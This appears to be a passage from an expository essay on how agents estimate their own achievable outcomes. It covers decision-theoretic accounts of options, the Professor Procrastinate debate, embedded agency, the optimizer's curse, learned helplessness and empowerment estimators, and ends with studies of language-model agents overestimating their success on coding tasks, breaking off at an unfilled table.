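EV(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where U(O) is the value of outcome O and the sum runs over the outcomes. The probabilities assume that the agent does A. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, objects that this works only for an agent that never fails to do what it chooses. He calls the assumption *action omnipotence*. Someone who would rather see a film than read at home can get to the cinema only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a strike. The expected value of going to the film doesn't include the strike, since on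 the assumption that she goes, the bus is running.

The natural fix is to evaluate trying to do something instead of doing it. Pollock imagines an offer of $10 to wiggle the left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle the right one, which is currently paralysed. If p is the probability that the paralysis will have worn off by then, trying to wiggle the right finger has an expected value of $100 × p, so it is the better choice when p is above 0.1.

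But an agent can't always try. If someone believes that a wooden block has burnt to ashes, nothing she does would count as trying to paint it red, even if the block is safe in the next room. An agent that plans to try something later may find that it has lost the necessary tool by then, or that it never learned where the thing is. Pollock therefore scores an act by

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)].

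Pollock subtracts the value of doing nothing because including it can favour the wrong act. Suppose an agent gets $10 whatever happens. Act A would bring another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that the agent will be able to try it. Act B is certain to bring another $1. Multiplying the full payoffs by the chance of being able to try gives $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly favours B. Multiplying only the extra money by that chance gives $5 for A and $1 for B. Pollock shows that his score ranks acts in the same order as the expected values of policies of the form "try A if you can".

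A Markov decision process avoids much of this, because the shopping robot's action is to take transport, not to arrive at the market. Pollock's criticism applies when a modeller names actions after their intended results. *What are our options? (again)*, a post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives an example. Bob correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. He can turn on the light by pressing it, but if turning on the light counted as one of his options, his deliberation would leave out the chance that the button does something else.

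### Options as decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, looks for a kind of option that avoids these failures altogether. He asks what a person should do given her beliefs, and sets three conditions on her options:

- she is able to do them;
- she believes that she is able to do them;
- anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

Ordinary acts don't meet these conditions. While hiking, Jane comes to a fast creek. She is able to cross it, and crossing would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. A double of Jane has the same beliefs but faces a creek she can't cross. If options were the acts an agent is actually able to perform, the two women ought to do different things, even though neither could tell which situation she was in.

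Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she can make now. Jane can decide to try the crossing or to turn back, and the expected value of each decision accounts for the chance of being swept away.

Pollock considered this proposal and rejected it. Deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry even if running would not, and he thinks such side effects have no bearing on whether he should run. Hedden takes the opposite view of a similar case, in which someone believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church but not people who oversleep. Deciding to stay at home is a bad idea for her, even though staying at home may look attractive on average because some ways of ending up there go unpunished. Hedden seems right about what she should do, since she can't choose to oversleep by accident. Pollock also objects that people often decide to go shopping and then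 never go, which lowers the value of the decision but not of the shopping. But an agent estimating whether there will be food in the house tonight needs to include the chance that it will decide to shop and then not go.

It isn't clear that decisions meet Hedden's own conditions. Suppose a demon is watching someone's brain and will strike her down if she is about to make a certain decision. She can't make that decision, while a person with the same beliefs and no demon can. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone in her position. But then whether they apply depends on something she can't detect, which is the kind of dependence he wanted to remove. Schwarz, in *Newly published*, also rejects the idea that options are intentions or acts of will, and thinks that no ordinary proposition can serve as an option.

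### Professor Procrastinate

Some failures to follow through are the agent's own doing. Holly Smith introduced the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the student's prospects are as follows.

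| What the professor does | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Accepts and reviews the paper | A first-rate job offer |
| Declines, so the student asks someone else | A second-rate job offer |
| Accepts and never reviews it | No offer |

Nothing prevents the professor from reviewing the paper. But if she accepted, she would freely put it off until it was too late. *Possibilists* hold that she should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to her. *Actualists* hold that she should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting.

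Both sides can agree about what she is able to do. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* says she "could" review the paper in the sense that there is a schedule of intentions that would lead her to review it if she followed it. This is close to saying that one of her policies results in the review. Smith proposed a narrower sense, in which an agent is able now to do something later only if wanting now to do it would lead her to do it. The professor lacks that ability because nothing she wants today would lead her to write the review. The two sides disagree about which sense should settle what she ought to do.

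Actualists object that a professor who follows the possibilist's advice leaves the student with nothing, and that the stakes could be far higher than a job. A friend who knew her habits would surely tell her to decline. People also reason this way about their own interests. For example, someone who knows she will be too frightened to board the plane shouldn't buy the ticket.

Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional duty to accept and do the review, and a separate conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to do it. As for the friend, Fred Feldman notes that giving advice is itself an act with consequences, so the best advice to give may be false. For example, if a child always does the opposite of what he is told and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

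Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily. The professor escapes a duty by being the sort of person who would neglect it. In a harsher case, a murderer will freely choose to kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today, although he could kill nobody. Actualists can reply that ignoring what he would do leads to nine more deaths, but it is hard to be comfortable with the verdict that he ought to kill.

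Jackson and Pargetter try to keep both judgements, that the professor ought to accept and write the review and that she ought to decline rather than accept. She can't do both, but they point out that if she did accept and write the review, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review. She would then have no duty to decline and would have done nothing wrong. Their view requires giving up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

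Possibilism can also excuse people too easily. Tonight, Apathetic Andy could play video games or read a philosopher's case for giving to charity. Either way, he could give tomorrow. Possibilism permits the games because both courses are equally good, even though Andy will give only if he does the reading.

In Hedden's theory, the professor should decide to decline. If she believes that she wouldn't carry out a decision to accept and review, she may be unable to make that decision. Hedden holds that she can still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that she is. Portmore's *What Are Our Options?* likewise limits options to what the agent can secure at the time.

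This dispute is about duty, and an agent can estimate its chances without settling it. The possibilist's figure is the professor's limit. Some policy of hers gets the student a first-rate offer, so her best chance is 1. The actualist's figure is the attainment to expect if she accepts today. Heitzig and Potham's capability is of this second kind, because it allows for a person's mistakes. Suppose a first-rate offer is worth 10 to the student, a second-rate one 6 and none 0, and that the professor writes the review with probability q once she has accepted. Then accepting is better for the student if 10q > 6, which means q must be above 0.6. Anyone who relies on her needs to know q. But q isn't fixed. If she blocks out tomorrow afternoon and tells a colleague to expect the review by six, q may rise, just as Andy's reading changes what he does the next day.

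### Agents inside the world they model

The professor predicts her later conduct as she would predict anyone else's. If an agent predicts the choice it is now making, it may no longer be able to compare its options.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and can hold the whole game in his mind. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and compare the results of every input. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold an exact model of it. Her choice of action is also a fact about the world, and she takes only one action. The formula for an agent's best chance takes a maximum over every policy, as if the agent were in Alexei's position.

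In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. The expected value of taking the $10 is then an average over cases with probability zero, so computing it requires dividing by zero.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it knows its own program, which first searches for a proof of how much money each choice would bring. The agent takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 brings more, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

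1. Suppose that a proof of S exists and the search is long enough to find it. The agent then takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent can prove this.
5. *Löb's theorem* states that whenever a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

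Each step of the reasoning is logically valid. The agent goes wrong by treating "if I take the $10, I get $0" as information about what the $10 is worth, when the statement holds only because the agent won't take the $10. Someone outside the problem would set the action to "take $10", as the do-operator does, and see that it brings $10. But the agent is a fixed program that provably takes the $5, so from the inside, taking the $10 is logically impossible, and most theories of counterfactuals don't cover logical impossibilities.

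The obvious repairs help only partly. If the agent looks for short proofs first, it finds the simple proof that $10 is more and takes the $10. But in a world that works the same way and is harder to predict, the shortest proof can be one that leads to the wrong choice. If the agent has some doubt about its own hardware, it can avoid dividing by zero, but its reasoning may be absurd. An agent that is almost sure it will turn left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and conclude that turning right is dangerous.

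A better fix is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns from experience what each one leads to. This can still mislead the agent, because a one-off action can have different results from a policy of taking that action. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its program. A single random theft might benefit the agent, since nobody could have foreseen it, but the interviewer would see a policy of stealing in the program and turn the agent down. The central bank that raised inflation by surprise faced the same problem.

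*Embedded Agency* uses the $10 example to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how people take the $10, which they do without difficulty. It does not predict that intelligent machines will start leaving $10 notes on the table. In a similar but more familiar error, an agent wrongly rates an action as bad, avoids it, and so never gets the experience that would correct the rating. Professor Procrastinate could be making this mistake. If she has always declined reviews, she has no evidence about what happens when she accepts, and being about to decline again doesn't supply any. If she has accepted twenty and written two, her low opinion of her chances does rest on such evidence.

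## Why estimates of the achievable range go wrong

Professor Procrastinate may be underestimating herself, but other agents overestimate what they can do. An agent that overestimates its best chance of success accepts goals it cannot fulfil, and one that underestimates it turns down goals it could have fulfilled. Overestimates are easier to correct through experience, because an agent sees the result of trying only when it accepts a goal.

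### Bounds from search and from relaxation

A technician has seven hours and three jobs to choose from. She earns nothing for a job she leaves unfinished.

| Job | Hours | Pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 5 | €60 | €12 |
| Pump | 4 | €44 | €11 |
| Fan | 3 | €30 | €10 |

A quick search selects the job with the highest hourly pay, then adds any other jobs that fit. It selects the boiler, which leaves two hours, too little time for any other job. She can therefore earn at least €60.

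To find an upper bound, suppose she could collect part of the pay for part of a job. This *relaxed* problem drops one of the real constraints, and her best plan in it is to repair the boiler and half the pump for €82. Every real plan is also allowed in the relaxed problem, so no real plan can earn more than €82.

A target of €50 is therefore within reach and €90 is not, but €70 could be either. To find out, she can consider the plans with and without the boiler separately. With the boiler, nothing else fits, so she earns €60. Without it, the pump and the fan take exactly seven hours and pay €74. The true limit is therefore €74, so the estimate from the search was too low and the one from the relaxation was too high. A method called *branch and bound* repeats such splits and discards any group of plans whose upper bound is below what the best plan found so far earns.

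Both bounds are only as good as the model. If the fan really takes four hours, the plan worth €74 doesn't exist.

A failed search gives much weaker evidence than an upper bound. Suppose an agent thinks it as likely as not that a good enough plan exists, and its search would find an existing one with probability d. After the search fails, the probability that a plan exists is

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan for its goal exists, and its search then finds none. The probability that a plan exists falls to 9% if the search finds existing plans 90% of the time, but only to 44% if it finds them 20% of the time. Twenty two-way choices make about a million policies, so if at most one of them works, an agent that has tried 10,000 without success should still put the probability at 49.8%. The agent also has to know how often its search finds existing plans,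 and that rate is zero for any kind of plan the search leaves out. For example, a route planner without train timetables will never find a train route, however long it runs.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent can become overconfident by choosing the plan that did best in testing, even if it tested every plan fairly. Suppose ten plans each succeed 60% of the time, and the agent tries each one 25 times. On average, the plan with the best record will have succeeded in about 75% of its trials. The agent might then accept a goal that requires 70% reliability, which none of its plans can provide.

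This is the *optimizer's curse*, which Smith and Winkler (2006) describe in *The optimizer’s curse*. Let V be an estimate and μ the true value of the same plan, and suppose each plan's estimate is correct on average. Call the plan that is really best b, and the plan with the highest estimate c. The estimate for c is never below the estimate for b, so

E[V(c)] ≥ E[V(b)] = μ(b) ≥ E[μ(c)].

On average, then, the chosen plan is worth no more than its estimate, and it is worth less whenever errors can change which plan looks best.

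To find out how much less, suppose n plans are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x. The probability that all n are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, so the expected value of the largest error is

∫ x × nφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Numerical integration gives these figures.

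| Plans compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overestimate, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A success rate measured over 25 trials has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points here. The best measured rate exceeded the true rate by 15 points, or 1.54 standard deviations. A wider search may find better plans, but it also finds plans whose measured success rates are inflated more by luck.

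The curse weakens when one plan is clearly better than the rest. For two plans, the expected overestimate falls from 0.56 to 0.06 if their true values are three standard deviations apart. Smith and Winkler simulated this effect, and their *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) reports that a simulation error made their figures wrong but that the pattern remained. Errors that all plans share don't cause the curse. If every plan relies on the same wrong bus timetable, the agent may overrate all of them, but picking the best-looking one doesn't add to the mistake.

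### Maximisation bias

*Q-learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, runs into the same problem at every step. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the attainable utility of taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves that estimate part of the way toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Because the maximum tends to pick out an action whose estimate is too high, the new estimate tends to be too high as well. This is *maximisation bias*.

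Suppose a robot can stop with nothing or enter a room with ten slot machines and play one of them. Each machine loses 10 cents per play on average, with a standard deviation of €1. After the robot has tried every machine once, the best one seems to offer a profit of about €1.44 per play, so entering the room looks like a good idea. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of plays, so the robot has to play each machine about 240 times before the best average typically drops below zero.

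In a longer task, the inflated value of the room also raises the estimate for the corridor that leads to it. If the corridor has several exits with uncertain values, choosing the exit with the highest estimate raises the corridor's estimate further above its true value.

### Three corrections and their costs

*Shrinkage* pulls each estimate toward the average for plans of its kind. If true values vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the estimates have errors with variance σ², both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

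m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose plans' true success rates vary around an average of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the errors in their records have a standard deviation of 10. True differences then account for 25/125, or 1/5, of the variance in the records. The estimate therefore keeps 1/5 of a record's distance from the average, so a record of 75% becomes an estimate of 63%. If these assumptions are right, selecting a plan for its high record adds no further bias, because 63% is already the average true rate among plans with that record.

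The drawback is that the agent needs to know m and τ. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates them from the records of all the plans together. Smith and Winkler's paper and a parallel paper both use this approach, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the parallel paper's co-authors. The approach works poorly with only a few plans, and it underestimates plans that really are unusually good. For example, a plan that truly succeeds 90% of the time, and has a record to match, gets an estimate of 66%.

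*Double estimators* separate choosing a plan from rating it. The agent splits its trials into two halves, picks the plan that did best in one half, and rates that plan by its results in the other. Luck in the half used for choosing has no effect on the rating. Hado van Hasselt applied this idea to Q-learning in 2010.

When an agent chooses a plan using half its data and rates that plan using the other half, the rating is correct on average for the chosen plan. It is too low on average as an estimate of the most the agent can achieve, because the agent sometimes chooses the wrong plan. Suppose two plans are worth 1 and 0, and each half of the data gives an estimate of each plan's value with a standard error of 1. The agent then picks the better plan 76% of the time, so the rating averages 0.76. Taking the higher of the two plans' estimates from all the data would give 1.08 on average, which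 is closer to the true limit of 1. If the agent can run more trials, it can use all its existing data to choose a plan and then test the chosen plan in new trials.

*Pessimistic estimates* subtract a margin for uncertainty. To be 95% sure that it isn't overrating one plan, an agent can subtract 1.64 standard deviations of the error. To be equally sure about all ten plans at once, it must subtract up to 2.58. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a plan with a record of 75% is rated 49% under the larger margin. This protects an agent that is about to make a promise, but it also rules out most plans that the agent hasn't tested much.

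### Errors over many steps

If each step of a plan succeeds with probability 0.99 and any failure is fatal, a 100-step plan succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. For the plan to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. An agent that treats 99% as practically certain will therefore badly overestimate a long plan's chance of success.

The *simulation lemma*, which comes from work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in the late 1990s, limits how far such errors can go. Suppose that, after any action in any state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true one. Then for every policy π and every goal G that concerns the first T steps,

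|P(G | π, model) − P(G | π, world)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε.

The proof runs the model and the world side by side, from the same state and under the same policy:

1. As long as both are in the same state, we can draw their next states together in such a way that they match with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. After T steps, the two runs are therefore still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ.
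3. The goal can come true in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated, so its two probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

The 100-step example shows that the error can be as large as the lemma allows. If the model leaves out a fatal failure that has a 1% chance of happening at each step, it predicts certain success, while the true probability of success is about 37%. The difference is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percentage points.

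The bound grows faster with the number of steps, T, when the agent is accumulating a total score. If it can earn up to one point per step, the runs have separated by step t with probability at most tε, so the expected totals differ by at most ε(1 + 2 + … + T), or about εT²/2. Since the lemma covers every policy, it also limits the error in the agent's best chance of success. The plan that is best in the model can fall short of the best actual plan by up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the chosen plan and underestimate the better one.

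Feedback can make long plans much more reliable than this arithmetic suggests. If a failed step does no harm and the agent can see the failure and try again, 105 attempts are enough to complete 100 steps about 99.9% of the time. If one failure in ten is fatal and the agent can repair the rest, the plan still succeeds about 90% of the time. The arithmetic also assumes that steps fail independently. If all failures come from a power cut that ruins one run in a hundred, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole plan.

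Some methods of predicting several steps ahead don't fully account for how uncertainty grows. Jung and colleagues applied a one-step model repeatedly, each time feeding in only the average of the previous prediction. They acknowledged that this tends to understate the spread of outcomes, but considered the error negligible because they looked only a few steps ahead, typically three or five.

The error from counting only the last random disturbance also depends on the system. Suppose gusts move a boat at random each minute, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the goal is to end up within 2 metres of the starting point. Counting only the last gust gives a 95% chance of success over any horizon. The true chance is 63% after five minutes and 16% after 100.

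### Traps and attempts that mislead

An agent can find errors in its model by acting and watching what happens, but it may find them too late to use what it learns. Suppose one of two unmarked doors leads to the market and the other locks behind the robot for good. As with the vault, some policy works, but the robot doesn't know which one and can't guarantee itself more than an even chance of reaching the market. It learns which door was right by going through one, but if it chose wrong, it can't go back.

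Guarantees for learning by trial and error usually assume that no such traps exist. Richens and colleagues' theorem, for instance, requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. If traps are possible, the agent needs information from elsewhere, such as a map, a harmless small-scale test or the records of others, which may be confounded.

An attempt can also fail because the agent invested too little. In *The resource elasticity of control*, Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2025) call control *elastic* if it depends on the time, money or effort an agent puts in. In their online game, 514 people could buy one, two or three tickets to try to board a train or plane to a treasure. On some of the game's planets one ticket was usually enough, on others only extra tickets gave a good chance of boarding, and on others no number of tickets helped much.

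Failing with three tickets is evidence that one ticket won't work either, but failing with one is only weak evidence about three. Participants bought more extra tickets only on planets where the extra tickets made a large difference. A model that makes such inferences also fitted their behaviour better than one that learns about each number of tickets separately. A single small attempt can therefore leave an agent with a low estimate of what it can achieve, which a larger attempt would have disproved.

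### Low estimates that prevent their own correction

Even an agent that tries a new plan may give it up too soon. Suppose an agent has a familiar plan that works half the time and a new one that works 70% of the time. It considers every success rate for the new plan equally likely at first, so after s successes and f failures its estimate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). If failures ever outnumber successes, this estimate falls below 1/2 and the agent goes back to the familiar plan for good. The probability of this is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. The agent's estimate then stays too low because it never tries the new plan again.

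By contrast, the agent always drops a new plan that works only 30% of the time eventually, after 2.5 attempts on average. It loses fewer good plans if it starts more optimistically. If it begins as though it had already seen two successes, it abandons the better plan only when actual failures outnumber actual successes by three, which happens with probability (3/7)³, or 8%. However, it then makes 7.5 attempts on average before dropping the bad plan.

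### Huys and Dayan on behavioural control

An agent may also expect little from its actions in general. Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan describe this as a prior belief about control, meaning one the agent holds before it has any evidence about the situation at hand. In *Psychiatry*, Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan use a simple notion of control, on which an agent has more of it if repeating an action tends to repeat the result. After N tries of an action, N(r) of which gave reward r, the agent expects r next time with probability

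[αB(r) + N(r)] / (α + N),

where B(r) gives every possible reward the same probability. If α is close to zero, the agent believes it has a lot of control and expects past results to recur. If α is large, it learns little from them.

In their example, a player has played a blue slot machine five times, winning 2 points twice and 4 points three times. The player hasn't tried an orange machine, and either machine can pay from 1 to 5 points. With one pull left, the blue machine is the better choice because it has averaged 3.2 points, while the player expects 3 from the orange one. With two pulls left, the better choice depends on what the player believes about control. The table gives the expected total if the player makes the better choice on the last pull.

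| Belief | Blue machine first | Orange machine first |
|---|---|---|
| High control (α near 0) | 6.40 | 6.72 |
| Low control (α = 5) | 6.21 | 6.16 |

A player who expects results to repeat can try the orange machine, stay with it if it pays 4 or 5, and otherwise go back to the blue one. Without that expectation, trying the orange machine isn't worthwhile, because the player gains too little from a lucky result.

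Huys and colleagues use this to explain *learned helplessness*. In the classic experiment, one rat can end electric shocks by turning a wheel, and a second gets the same shocks but can do nothing about them. Both then go into a box where they can escape shocks by running to the other side. The rat that had control learns to escape, as does a rat that had no shocks before, but the rat without control generally doesn't. The two shocked rats received the same shocks, so the difference between them must come from control. On the Bayesian account, the helpless rat has learned to expect little control, and it still expects little in the box, so it has little reason to explore.

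To test the idea in people, Huys and colleagues had 17 healthy volunteers and 15 patients with depression play slot machines in 100 imaginary rooms. The machines were erratic in the first 50 rooms and mostly reliable in the rest. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about hopelessness played as if they expected more erratic results, and this link was much stronger in the second half, when the machines were mostly reliable. Combined with a measure of sensitivity to reward, this expectation was enough to classify 83% of participants correctly as patients or healthy from their play alone. However, the groups were small and differed in age, and the study included no patients with other disorders, so the pattern may not be specific to depression.

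Huys and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of control is too simple. An agent would score well if every action reliably led to the same result, because that result is perfectly predictable, even though the agent has no influence over it. An agent that could bring about any outcome except the one it wants would also score well. Their measure therefore captures whether exploring is worthwhile in a given environment, not whether the agent can attain its goal.

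Larger studies support parts of the account. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (2025), Granwald, Dayan and colleagues asked 279 people to choose between accepting a loss and paying for a chance to avoid it. Participants could fight a robber in one task and repair a machine in another. A model in which each person had a single prior belief for both tasks fitted their choices best. People with more optimistic priors also reported more positive feelings, though the correlation was weak.

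Researchers disagree about what people learn when they give up. People might stop exploring because they lack control, because the average reward is low or because rewards are rare. In *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, Teodorescu and Erev tried to separate these causes and found that the frequency of rewards mattered more than control. Hew and Bramley found the opposite in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*. Their 93 participants moved sliders to keep another slider inside a target zone. Those who had trained with little control intervened less often later, even though everyone then had the same control. The size of the target zone made no significant difference. The agent that gave up a good plan in 43% of cases had no belief about control, so a string of failures is enough to make a low estimate permanent.

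A belief in low control may also reduce planning. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, by Lieder, Goodman and Huys, reports simulations in which an agent had reason to put more mental effort into planning the more control it believed it had. An agent that expects little control will then search less, find fewer plans and take the poor result as confirmation that it has little control.

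### Estimating ability in large environments

Attainable utility requires a separate calculation for every goal. With 20 yes-or-no features, four actions and 30 goals, a full table has about 126 million entries. A neural network can replace the table by generalising between similar states, but this also spreads errors between them. Maximisation bias affects the estimate for each goal separately, and the agent has the least data about goals that it never pursues.

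Exact methods for computing empowerment have to compare the results of all action sequences. In Jung and colleagues' method, the work grows with the square of the number of sequences. For the agent on the tiled floor, five steps give about 10 million pairs of sequences, and ten steps give nearly 10¹⁴. The method needs many random samples for each pair.

*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) avoids most of this work by treating the distributions of outcomes as bell curves, for which the calculation has a simple formula. On a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, the method correctly gave the upright position the highest empowerment. In other systems, assuming bell curves can produce large overestimates. Suppose every action throws a ball either far to the left or far to the right, 100 times further than random disturbances move it. Two distinguishable outcomes allow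 at most 1 bit of empowerment, but the formula gives 6.6 bits because a single bell curve with the same overall spread also covers the places in between, where the ball never lands.

*Variational* methods, which replace a difficult distribution by one that a computer can learn, produce underestimates instead. They train a guesser q to infer the agent's action A from the outcome S′. For any guesser,

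I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A | S′)],

where H(A) is the entropy of the action. The gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities of the actions, given the outcome, from the guesser's. It closes only if the guesser is perfect.

Suppose an agent can enter any of four rooms and picks one at random, so the true figure is 2 bits. A half-trained guesser gives its top guess a probability of 0.7 and the other three rooms 0.1 each, and its top guess is right 70% of the time. The bound is then 2 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.64 bits. The bound is 1.36 bits too low because the guesser needs more training, while the agent's control is unchanged.

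If the agent has only two rooms to choose from in a place the guesser knows well, the bound there can be a full bit. An agent that maximises the bound would then prefer that place to the unfamiliar one with four rooms. If it stayed there, the guesser wouldn't get the data it needs to improve its guesses about the unfamiliar place, so the low estimate for that place can also perpetuate itself.

Even with a perfect guesser, the estimate would still leave out some of the agent's abilities. Empowerment is defined using the best distribution over actions, but the bound applies to whichever distribution the agent uses in training. The estimate therefore leaves out anything the agent could do by watching and reacting if that distribution contains only fixed sequences of actions, or any skills the agent hasn't learned if it contains only a limited set of learned skills.

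Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained two networks to predict the agent's next observation and gave only one of them the agent's action as input. The agent received a bonus proportional to how much worse the network without the action predicted. They can relate this bonus to a lower bound on empowerment only under three assumptions. One is that the difference between the networks' errors approximates the difference between the quantities the networks are meant to estimate. This should hold if both networks are off by about the same amount, but otherwise the bonus can be too large or too small.

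In a small world of three connected rooms, agents with the empowerment bonus took about 670,000 steps on average to learn to reach the goal, compared with 6.7 million without it. Agents with a novelty bonus instead took 330,000. The empowerment bonus worked best in another world, and there was no significant difference in a third. Massari and colleagues measured learning speed, which a bonus can improve even if it estimates empowerment poorly.

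## How well AI agents predict their own success

An AI agent built on a language model can estimate its chance of completing a task without computing an achievable range. Several research groups have compared such estimates with what the agents then did. To see what these comparisons measure, suppose an agent estimates its chances on six tasks and then attempts them all.

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F |
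|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 95% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| Result | Solved | Solved | Failed | Solved | Failed | Failed |

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match its success rates. A well-calibrated agent solves about 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 70% chance of solving. An agent whose estimates average 75% but that solves only half the tasks is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

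*Discrimination* is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Of the nine success-failure pairs here, only C and D are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

An agent that answered 50% for every task would be calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help in choosing among the tasks. The overconfident agent's estimates are easier to improve. If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, the agent accepts all six tasks and breaks even. If it first subtracted 25 points from each estimate, it would accept only A, B and C and earn $1. Its AUROC would stay the same, because the subtraction doesn't change the order of the estimates.

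### Betting on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a failure would be very costly. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning that their estimates distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their success. Successive Claude models did become less overconfident and better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, although most still did the latter less well than several Llama and GPT models.

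The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, but the model could decline any contract. Every model had solved half of the tasks before, and every model had failed the other half. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its program was correct, and the researchers had instructed it to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence.

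The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and greatly increased their profits. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal share. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning about zero profit, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model remained at least somewhat overconfident.

The models that learned barely improved their discrimination, and earned more mainly because they declined more contracts. This helped because their estimates already ranked the tasks better than chance, and a model that accepts every contract doesn't use that ranking. Declining at random wouldn't have helped, because half of the remaining contracts would still have failed.

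Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions fitted their estimates. For each level of profit so far, they looked for an estimated chance of success above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all decisions. The researchers conclude that the models chose roughly rationally and did badly because their estimates were too high. They also used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money, and found that every model preferred more money to less. Their formula gives this result for any thresholds between 0 and 100%, so this second check could hardly fail. The first check is more informative, but each model had to give its estimate and its decision in the same line, which probably made the two more consistent.

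In both experiments the researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a task before estimating its chance of success. The results may therefore understate how well reasoning models can predict their own success with reasoning switched on.

### Estimates during and after an attempt

An agent does not always judge its chances better once it has started work. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks that involved repairing real software, and asked them for a new estimate of their chances after each action. This time, they ran four of the ten with hidden reasoning switched on. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less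 overconfident. In four of the ten models, the final estimate was significantly better than the first at separating tasks the model would solve from those it would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. For each attempt, a second copy of the same model could read the code but not run or change it. This copy estimated the chance of success before the attempt, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished *patch* (the proposed change to the code). In one version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before estimating. The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, with AUROC in brackets.

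| Model | Tasks solved | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
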